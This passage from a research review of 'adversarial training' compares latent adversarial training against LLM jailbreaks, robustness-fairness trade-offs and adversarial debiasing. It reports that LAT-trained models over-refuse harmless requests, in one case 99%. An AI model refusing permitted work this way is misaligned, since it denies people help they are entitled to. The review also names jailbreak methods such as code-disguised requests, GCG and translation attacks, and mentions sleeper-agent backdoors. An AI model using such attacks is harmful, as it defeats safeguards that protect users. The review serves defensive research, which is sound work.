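Targeted LAT barely helped against requests disguised as code, and the new method gained most on these requests. Chen and colleagues found that some of the learned directions made the model answer in code. This fits their explanation, because it means the training had probably included something like the attack.

They also claim that variety matters more than the number of directions, because training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512. But the only smaller set they compared was a single direction aimed at a fixed answer. To separate the effect of variety from that of number, they would also need to train on 64 similar directions. They acknowledge that their adversary, like every earlier one, only adds a vector to the existing activations and so reaches only nearby ones.

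### Harmless requests that LAT models refuse

The later studies also measured how often models refuse harmless requests, a problem that had seemed minor in the first jailbreak tests. The table gives the share of requests each model refused from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Merzouk and colleagues used an especially hard subset, so their figures are higher throughout.

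| Study and model | Before training | Targeted LAT | The study's own method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merzouk and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 53% | 99% | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Targeted LAT increased these refusals in every case and almost quadrupled them for three of the models. Both newer methods led to fewer refusals than targeted LAT, but still more than the original models. Chen and colleagues had also trained on 1,000 other requests from OR-Bench, which may have helped their method on this test. In the earlier personality study, Le and colleagues found that personality training had hardly any advantage over LAT on the hard subset, with 97.3% of requests refused after personality training and 99.6% after LAT.

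Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-2 model answered 96.2% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. Le and colleagues tested a LAT version of the same base model on a different set of harmless requests, and it answered only 13%. It also scored 7.7% on school mathematics problems, compared with 24.4% for the original model. The two teams may also have used different training settings, so both answer rates could be correct. Because published results vary this much, a developer can't rely on them to predict the side effects of LAT and has to measure those effects on the finished model.

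## Whether one method delivers what another promises

A developer who has trained a model by one method may want to claim the benefit of another, for example that a classifier resistant to tampering must also treat groups equally. One can test such a claim by training a model with the first method and measuring the property that the second is meant to produce. The results so far are mixed. Perturbation training does not equalize error rates and can widen the gaps between classes, and models trained only for fairness can become unfair when their inputs change slightly. Adversarial debiasing does make it harder to infer a person's sex or race from a model's predictions, although the proof assumes conditions that the training does not guarantee.

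### Gaps between classes after perturbation training

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences in the table.

| Class | Error on ordinary images, ordinary training | Error on ordinary images, PGD training | Error under attack, PGD training |
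|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

PGD training made all four classes more robust, since the ordinary network got every image wrong under attack. But cats gained far less robust accuracy than cars and lost far more accuracy on ordinary images, where the gap between the two classes grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. A buyer could learn little about either class from the PGD-trained network's average robust accuracy of about 44%. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* reports that training with a larger perturbation limit widens the gap in robust accuracy further.

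Wider gaps might simply follow from lower overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues answer this with a proof for two classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose a classifier labels each example using a single number. The numbers are normally distributed in each class, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the easy class, and mean 6 and standard deviation 2 in the hard class. The classes are equally common, the classifier separates them with a cutoff, and an attacker can move any number by up to 1. The table gives the results for three cutoffs.

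| Aim of the cutoff | Cutoff | Error, easy class | Error, hard class | Average error under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewest errors on ordinary data | 2.22 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Equal errors in both classes | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 2.66 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The robust cutoff is farther from the easy class because that class is tightly packed, so an attacker could push many of its members over a nearby cutoff. The average error on ordinary data rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, but the gap in error between the classes grows from less than 2 points to more than 4.

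Conversely, equalizing the errors in the same example makes the classifier easier to attack. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove that in this kind of problem, fairness and robustness move the cutoff in opposite directions. The conflict comes from the unequal spread of the two classes; if both had the same standard deviation, all three cutoffs would be 3. Tran and colleagues report a similar effect in image classifiers, but they enforced fairness with a penalty on unequal losses, so their results are not direct evidence about adversarial debiasing.

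Developers can reduce the gaps between classes if they train for that purpose. Xu and colleagues measured each class's errors during training, gave more weight to classes with high error rates, and trained classes that were easy to attack against larger perturbations. These changes lowered the worst class's error from 82.7% to 69.5% under attack and from 33.8% to 26.8% on ordinary images. The average error on ordinary images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. Extra weight alone did not work well for robustness. When the researchers increased the weight on attacked images of deer, the network made more mistakes on unaltered ones.

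*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reviews later methods that adjust the attack for each class, train directly for the worst class, or shift robustness between similar classes. Researchers were still proposing new fixes in 2026, according to *GF-Score* (2026).

### Gaps between groups of people

These results compare labels such as cats and cars, so they do not show how perturbation training affects women and men. Rivas and Frank (2026) studied that question with the census income data in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. Their attacker could change six numerical entries, such as age and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. They trained one network normally, one with PGD, and one with PGD and a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The table shows averages over three runs. The last column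 is the share of high-earning men the network recognized as high earners minus the same share for women.

| Training | Balanced accuracy under attack | Parity gap, ordinary data | Parity gap under attack | Recognition gap under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| PGD | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| PGD with a parity limit | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

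PGD training stopped the attack from widening the parity gap but left the original gap almost unchanged. A robust model can therefore reliably preserve an unequal pattern of decisions. Adding the limit roughly halved the gap, but the network then recognized high-earning women more often than high-earning men. The recognition gap varied by about five points between runs, so its exact size is uncertain. Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work in which adversarial training on the same data worsened a measure based on equalized odds.

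### Fair decisions under small changes

A parity gap compares group averages, which can be equal even when many people score close to the cutoff. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 0.50. In each of two groups, half the applicants score 0.52 and half score 0.48, so the parity gap is zero. An attacker who can raise or lower each score by 0.03 could get everyone in one group approved and everyone in the other refused.

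*On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an adversarial attack can make a model that seems fair perform unequally across groups. Two of the same researchers had reported an example in *To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023). They trained a classifier to predict gender on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labeled attributes. Its true positive rates for younger and older people differed by 0.03 before an attack and by 0.86 after an attack with a perturbation limit of 0.1.

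The attack uses PGD to increase the difference between the groups' average scores rather than the loss. It raises scores in the advantaged group, which has the higher average, and lowers them in the disadvantaged group. An attack on accuracy would also lower the scores of creditworthy applicants from the disadvantaged group and raise those of uncreditworthy applicants from the advantaged group. For all other applicants, the two attacks push scores in opposite directions.

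This overlap helps to explain why perturbation training can protect fairness. In Chai and Wang's tests on four datasets, models with ordinary fairness methods quickly became unfair under attack. Models trained with PGD against attacks on accuracy stayed fairer, and models that combined PGD with a fairness method did best. Rivas and Frank also found that PGD training kept the parity gap stable. Chai and Wang prove bounds that connect the two kinds of robustness, but these loosen as the people being compared become less alike.

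Chai and Wang did not include adversarial debiasing in their comparison of fairness methods, so their experiments do not show how well it would resist the attack. The threat model also requires the attacker to alter many people's inputs to create a gap across a whole population. An insider or a faulty data supplier could do this more easily than a single applicant.

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that an attacker who altered the training data could reduce accuracy significantly more when the model had to satisfy equalized odds. A fairness constraint gives small groups the same importance as large ones, so a few false records in a small group can have a large effect.

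### Debiasing as protection for private attributes

An attribute inference attack tries to infer a personal attribute, such as race, from a model's prediction about someone. The debiasing adversary makes the same kind of guess, so training against it should help protect against the attack. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) tests this on census, criminal justice, medical and face data. The attacker sees only the model's predicted probabilities but has records of other people whose attributes are known. The attacker trains a new model on those records, then adjusts that model's cutoff because some groups are much larger than others.

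Against ordinary models, this attack predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% in the census data and 79% in the face data. After adversarial debiasing, its balanced accuracy was close to 50%, the level of guessing, on all four datasets. The attack still failed when the target model came from Alabama and the attacker's records came from other states. Debiasing also made the models significantly less accurate at their own tasks.

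The proof that no attack of this kind can beat guessing holds only if the predicted probability is completely independent of the attribute. Adversarial debiasing does not guarantee this, so a developer still has to run the attack on the finished model. For example, Han and colleagues' probe could still identify dialect from the output of their debiased classifier.

When the attacker sees only a yes or no, the earlier bound linking the parity gap to balanced accuracy becomes exact, so an attacker can reach 55% balanced accuracy when the gap is 10 points. Equalized odds is not enough to prevent this. The perfect predictor in the earlier lending example satisfied equalized odds but had a parity gap of 20 points, so an attacker who guesses the first group for every approval and the second for every refusal reaches 60% balanced accuracy.

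A debiased model is not necessarily private, because the protection covers only one way of obtaining one kind of private information. An attacker with access to the hidden layer may still find the attribute there. Aalmoes and colleagues also cite work in which fairness methods made it easier for an attacker to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

### Making irrelevant changes the perturbation set

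Fairness can follow directly from robustness if the adversary is allowed to make only changes that should not affect a decision. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) starts from studies in which researchers send employers the same résumé under different names. If a screening model does worse on the edited résumés, it is treating applicants unequally. The paper aims for individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, whereas demographic parity and equalized odds compare groups.

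Consider a screening model with the score

$$s=2q+wn-1$$

where q measures qualifications from 0 to 1, and n runs from −1 to 1 depending on which of two groups more often uses the applicant's name. The model invites everyone with a positive score. If w is 0.5, an applicant with q = 0.6 scores 0.7 with a name at one extreme and −0.3 with a name at the other. The name alone decides the outcome.

An adversary that can change n freely but not q can move the score by at most w in either direction from 2q − 1, so the decision is the same for every name when |2q − 1| is greater than w. This is the margin calculation for a linear classifier, applied to names instead of pixels. If qualifications are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition holds for 50% of applicants when w is 0.5 and for 90% when w is 0.1. Training against the worst name pushes w toward zero, because the adversary always chooses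 a name that counts against the correct answer.

Real data rarely have one column for the name's effect. Yurochkin and colleagues therefore use a distance d that ignores sensitive directions in the data, which experts specify or an algorithm learns. For each training example x with label y, the adversary looks for the x′ that maximizes

$$L(x',y)-\lambda\,d(x,x')^2$$

The distance assigns zero to changes along a sensitive direction and a large value to changes in qualifications. The algorithm raises the penalty λ on changes when their average distance exceeds a set limit, then updates the model on the altered examples. Yurochkin and colleagues prove that the trained model will be close to fair on new data if a fair and accurate model of that type exists, the training set is large enough, and the distance is nearly right. The last condition is the hardest to check because it depends on a judgment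 about which differences between people matter.

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, provide a proof for each person. Their method divides the work between three parties:

1. A regulator writes a rule for who counts as similar, such as people who differ only in race and slightly in numerical attributes.
2. A data producer trains an encoder to give similar people similar representations, searching for pairs that violate this and training on them.
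3. For each person, the producer calculates a radius that contains the representations of everyone similar.
4. A data consumer trains a classifier to withstand disturbances to the representation, then checks whether its decision stays the same throughout that radius.

The consumer's training resembles LAT, but the producer has proved that the radius covers every relevant input, a guarantee that LAT's limit lacks. A proof about disturbances within the radius therefore also applies to real people. The table shows results for a rule that allows differences in certain categories and small numerical changes. The baseline is the same system with the encoder trained without the fairness term.

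| Dataset | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, fair training | People certified, baseline | People certified, fair training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Census income | 83.3% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| Medical records | 80.7% | 80.7% | 24.7% | 97.3% |
| German credit | 76.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Law school | 84.4% | 84.5% | 11.6% | 28.9% |

The law school result is much weaker, which Ruoss and colleagues attribute to the small weight they gave fairness on that dataset. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to images, using a generative model to define which faces count as similar. The certificate then depends on how well that model represents the changes to a face that should not matter.

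Individual fairness does not imply equal outcomes for groups. In the screening example, the model could ignore names and still invite fewer people from one group if q rewards unpaid internships that its members can't afford. Demographic parity can also conflict with the name test. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's debiased model equalized approvals by lowering one group's scores, so changing only a person's recorded group would change their score. Ruoss and colleagues note that a model could satisfy their definition of individual fairness by treating everyone equally badly.

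### Robust image encoders and jailbreaks

Many vision-language models use an image encoder to turn a picture into activations that the language model can process. If perturbation training makes those activations more stable, it should make the system harder to jailbreak with slight pixel changes. That is no reason to expect protection from a typed jailbreak, which does not pass through the encoder, or from a picture of a page of harmful instructions, which an accurate encoder should represent faithfully.

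A developer who wants to claim this benefit should compare two versions of the system that differ only in the encoder. The attacks should include pixel changes optimized against the whole system, pictures of written instructions, and typed prompts. If only the pixel changes become less successful, the encoder has made the system more robust to altered images but has not made the language model better at refusing harmful requests.

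## Where the shared name has misled

Published definitions of "adversarial training" differ so much that some have no procedure in common, so a reader could credit one method with another's results. The name caused this mistake only if someone used evidence about one method to support a claim about another because both were called adversarial training. An exaggerated claim alone does not show this, because the author might have overstated the method's results whatever it was called.

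### Definitions in print

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, defined adversarial training as a defense that works by "injecting adversarial examples into the training set". They wrote this draft for NIST, which replaced it in 2023. Where their sources disagreed, they prioritized recent, general and common usage, so the definition is a fair guide to what security researchers meant at the time. They excluded biased data because it is not a deliberate attack.

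NIST's 2025 edition is narrower, since it describes training on examples that the developer keeps generating during training. It is also less consistent, because its description excludes LAT, yet a later passage on jailbreaks cites Sheshadri and colleagues' paper on LAT under "adversarial training methods". NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified input, whereas LAT modifies activations.

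Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training: A Survey*, use the term for perturbation training, which they write as a min-max formula with a limit on how far each input may change. The machine-learning newsletter TWIML, in *Oh so Adversarial, Part I*, instead uses it to mean "pitting two neural networks against each other", as generative adversarial networks do, and treats attacks on a model's inputs as a separate subject. Burst, writing at Heidelberg University, covers both meanings and warns against confusing them.

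*An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) uses "adversarial training" to mean a debiasing method. Its predictor estimates whether an emergency patient has COVID-19. A second network receives the predicted probability and the true diagnosis, and is trained to infer the patient's ethnicity or hospital. Neither network trains on altered inputs.

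| Source | Perturbation training with new attacks | Training on a stored set of altered inputs | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabassi and colleagues | Included | Included | Excluded |
| NIST, 2025 | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Included | Excluded by the formula | Excluded by the formula, but listed as an application |
| TWIML | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
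| Burst | Included | Included | Included under a second meaning |
| Yang, Soltan and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded | Included |

Adversarial testing is also different from adversarial training. NIST's 2025 glossary has no entry for adversarial training, but it defines red teaming as a structured testing effort to find flaws. A developer can red-team a model and release it unchanged, or train it on attacks and never test the result. If a law, code or contract requires only adversarial testing, a developer can't comply just by reporting adversarial training.

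### A debiasing study in a survey of altered inputs

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' survey shows the confusion most clearly. It defines adversarial training as training on altered inputs, then lists "healthcare debiasing" among the tasks to which it "has been successfully applied", with the COVID-19 study as the example. By the survey's own definition, that study did not use adversarial training. A reader who knew only the survey could wrongly conclude that training on altered patient records had reduced ethnic bias.

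The shared name is a likely explanation, since the study's title contains the words "adversarial training framework". The survey may also use the term more broadly than its formula suggests, because elsewhere it counts domain-adversarial methods as a kind of adversarial training. Careless reading could explain both this entry and the one for Xu and colleagues' paper on robustness and fairness, which the survey describes as a study of differences between the layers of a network. The paper was about differences between classes, such as cats and cars.

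The error also had little effect on the survey's argument. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues don't go on to claim that perturbation training makes decisions fair. They list fairness among the method's unsolved problems, although by fairness they mostly mean equal robustness across classes, not equal treatment of groups of people.

The word "successfully" also overstates the COVID-19 results. Yang, Soltan and colleagues tested their models on 72,223 patients from four English hospital groups. They measured how much the true positive rate, the share of infected patients a model identified, varied between ethnic groups. The table gives the standard deviation of that rate in percentage points.

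| Hospital group | Ordinary training | With the adversary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oxford | 3.87 | 2.24 |
| Portsmouth | 4.90 | 4.80 |
| Birmingham | 9.85 | 9.75 |
| Bedfordshire | 9.64 | 9.54 |

The spread fell clearly only at Oxford, where the training data came from. In Bedfordshire, the two models' overall detection rates differed by 0.7 percentage points, or one patient out of 144, so the small change there may reflect a single diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that the models did not fully satisfy equalized odds, but they overclaim when they write that the adversary "demonstrably improved outcome fairness". They justify using an adversary by citing earlier debiasing work on salaries and reoffending, so there is no sign that they relied on the reputation of robustness research.

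Two medical reviews could mislead readers about which method they mean. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* introduces adversarial learning as a way of generating false samples, then uses the term "generator" for a model that estimates heart-disease risk and produces no such samples. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* lists "adversarial training" among the ways to reduce bias. A hospital developer who looked up the phrase in NIST's taxonomy might train on altered images instead of adding a debiasing adversary. That might do little to reduce bias, since PGD training left the parity gap almost unchanged in Rivas and Frank's experiment. NIST also warns that a system optimized for robustness may become less fair. Neither review shows that anyone has confused the methods in this way.

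### From a min-max formula to a guarantee

A min-max formula defines what the developer wants to minimize, but it does not show that training succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues distinguish this goal from the result. They measure robustness by how far a permitted change to the input can move the model's output. Attacks give a lower bound on that movement and certificates give an upper bound, whereas adversarial training is only a strategy for reducing it.

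Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a score 0.15 above the cutoff. An attack lowers the score by 0.08, and a certificate proves that no permitted change can lower it by more than 0.25. The largest possible drop is therefore between 0.08 and 0.25, so the lender still doesn't know whether a permitted change could reverse the decision. Knowing that the developer used a min-max objective would not settle the question.

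Mądry and colleagues came close to this inference when they connected their min-max training to "guaranteed robustness". The phrase went further than their evidence, though they presented the missing step as a conjecture. The shared name did not cause the overstatement, because they were writing about the method they had used and argued from optimization theory and experiments with image classifiers, not from proofs about generative adversarial networks.

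The term "min-max" could still mislead readers, because it doesn't identify a single method either. Burst uses it only for competing networks and contrasts it with training on adversarial examples, while Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use it for that training. Someone who read both could wrongly apply Goodfellow and colleagues' proof about an ideal generator to an image classifier, though neither Burst nor Zhao, Zhang and colleagues make this mistake.

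### From a stored set of attacks to robust optimization

Tabassi and colleagues' definition covers a developer who alters 10,000 images once and adds them to the training data. If x′ᵢ is the stored version of image i, and the alteration is within the permitted set 𝒮, then for any weights θ

$$L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

Training lowers the loss on the stored set but can leave the worst-case loss high, so a low loss on the stored set is no evidence of a low worst-case loss.

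Results from language processing show how this can look like success. Burst describes researchers who fooled sentiment classifiers with paraphrases and then added paraphrases to the training data. The classifiers did better on test sets with paraphrases added in the same way. Other researchers found that training on distracting sentences helped only if the sentences varied enough. Burst concludes that more research is needed on whether such training helps with text not written as an attack.

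NIST's newer description avoids this problem but oversimplifies in another way by claiming that stronger training attacks produce more resilient models. Switching from FGSM to PGD does make models more resilient, but raising the perturbation limit does not always do so. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a larger limit made models less robust to unseen attacks.

Nasr and colleagues broke several language-model defenses that had looked strong against fixed attacks. Those results show that the original tests were too weak, which is evidence of overclaiming. They are not evidence of confusion over the name, because they do not show that the developers had relied on the success of PGD training with images.

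### From a fooled adversary to a removed attribute

The documentation for AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, contains a direct example of this inference. It says that adversarial debiasing "leads to a fair classifier" because the predictions can't carry group information "that the adversary can exploit". Even if training succeeds completely, this applies only to the particular adversary used, and a better one could still find group information in the predictions. The explanation also doesn't specify which definition of fairness the classifier satisfies.

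Elazar and Goldberg found that new probes could still detect race after the adversary used in training did no better than chance. Their adversary was given the model's representation, but one given the predictions can also fail to detect information they contain.

Another reason to check is that AIF360 gives the adversary a default weight of 0.1. In Zhao and Gordon's experiments, an adversary with that weight did not reduce the parity gap. AIF360's default may work better, since weights in different programs are not directly comparable, but a developer can find out only by measuring approval and error rates for each group.

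The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing* page is more careful, warning that the method "provides no formal guarantees about bias elimination" and that a weak adversary may miss subtle biases. It also recommends AIF360 as a resource, so a developer who follows the link may read this warning before AIF360's promise.

The claim in AIF360's documentation closely resembles Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's debiasing theorem with its conditions left out. The documentation does not appeal to robustness against altered inputs. The claim is therefore the clearest example of a faulty inference, but it is also an overstatement about a single method.

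### From a disturbed activation to a covered input

In 2019, several years before the LAT papers, Burst asked whether developers could perturb word embeddings during training, as some researchers had done, or add noise to hidden states, and "not worry about adversarial input". He answered no, because attacks made of readable text still fooled the models.

One method he describes keeps perturbed embeddings closer to real text by moving each one only toward the embeddings of other words. If the search moves "good" partway toward "decent", the resulting embedding doesn't correspond to any word. But the direction suggests an attack somebody could type, replacing "good" with "decent", which a tester can then try on the model. Ordinary embedding perturbations don't suggest a replacement word to test.

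Casper and colleagues also avoid the faulty inference, because they say that some disturbed activations correspond to no real input and they test LAT on separate attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues' claim to have solved the sleeper-agent problem goes beyond the backdoors they tested, but they based it on their own LAT experiments, not on the record of another kind of adversarial training. NIST describes their paper modestly, citing it among methods that aim to make harmful capabilities harder to reach and adding that current models remain highly vulnerable.

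There is little evidence that the name itself has misled anyone. The main evidence is one survey entry, which has other possible explanations. A systematic search of papers, product documentation and purchasing decisions might find more cases, particularly among people who never read the original studies.

### The case for keeping a common name

A shared name can also help researchers apply lessons from one field to another. Schwinn and colleagues describe a decade in which researchers proposed defenses for image classifiers and others broke them, often with existing attacks. They draw lessons from this for language models, including that testers should assume the attacker knows how a defense works, because a defense that depends on secrecy fails once someone discovers the secret. NIST likewise recommends that researchers who propose a defense also try to break it.

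The same approach is useful in debiasing, where a new probe trained on a frozen encoder resembles an adaptive attack because the tester chooses it after the defense is fixed. The link to generative networks also helps. The Alan Turing Institute warns that debiasing may suffer from the convergence problems "common to adversarial training", which is a useful warning if readers understand that the phrase refers to two competing networks.

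Burst describes a method that combines adversarial examples with competing networks. A language model writes new sentence pairs, and a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Training updates the classifier to lower its loss and the language model to raise it, so the language model learns to write harder examples. Someone who thought the two ideas were unrelated might not have tried this.

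These benefits are real, but the shared name may not have caused them. Many of the researchers who test language models previously worked on images and could have brought the same methods under any name. The analogy also has limits. Schwinn and colleagues argue that following the old testing rules is not enough for language models. The phrase "adversarial training" is worth keeping because it points to this history, but it describes poorly what a developer did.

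### Wording that avoids the problem

A useful claim about adversarial training describes the adversary, what it could change and within what limit, and then reports the tests and their results. Schwinn and colleagues suggest stating the attacker's goal, knowledge, constraints and computing effort for each test. The developer should also report any loss of ordinary performance caused by the training. The table gives fuller versions of "we used adversarial training" for four models, based on published results.

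| Method | More informative wording |
|---|---|
| Perturbation training (Mądry and colleagues) | "We trained on images altered by a seven-step gradient search, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The model classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step search with the same limit, and 87.3% without an attack." |
| Adversarial debiasing (Yang, Soltan and colleagues) | "We trained the predictor against a network that guessed ethnicity from the predicted probability and the true diagnosis. The standard deviation of true positive rates across ethnic groups fell from 3.87 to 2.24 percentage points at Oxford and from 9.85 to 9.75 at Birmingham." |
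| Red-team fine-tuning (Markasserithodi and colleagues) | "We trained on refusals of harmful requests that an attacker model had rewritten, over three rounds. On five attack methods not used in training, the average harm score fell from 0.48 to 0.12, but translation attacks worked as well as before. After the first round, the model answered only 44.4% of safe requests that resembled dangerous ones." |
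| LAT (Sheshadri and colleagues) | "We trained the model to refuse while a gradient search disturbed its embeddings and four of its layers within set limits. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. None of the attacks was a conversation with a person." |
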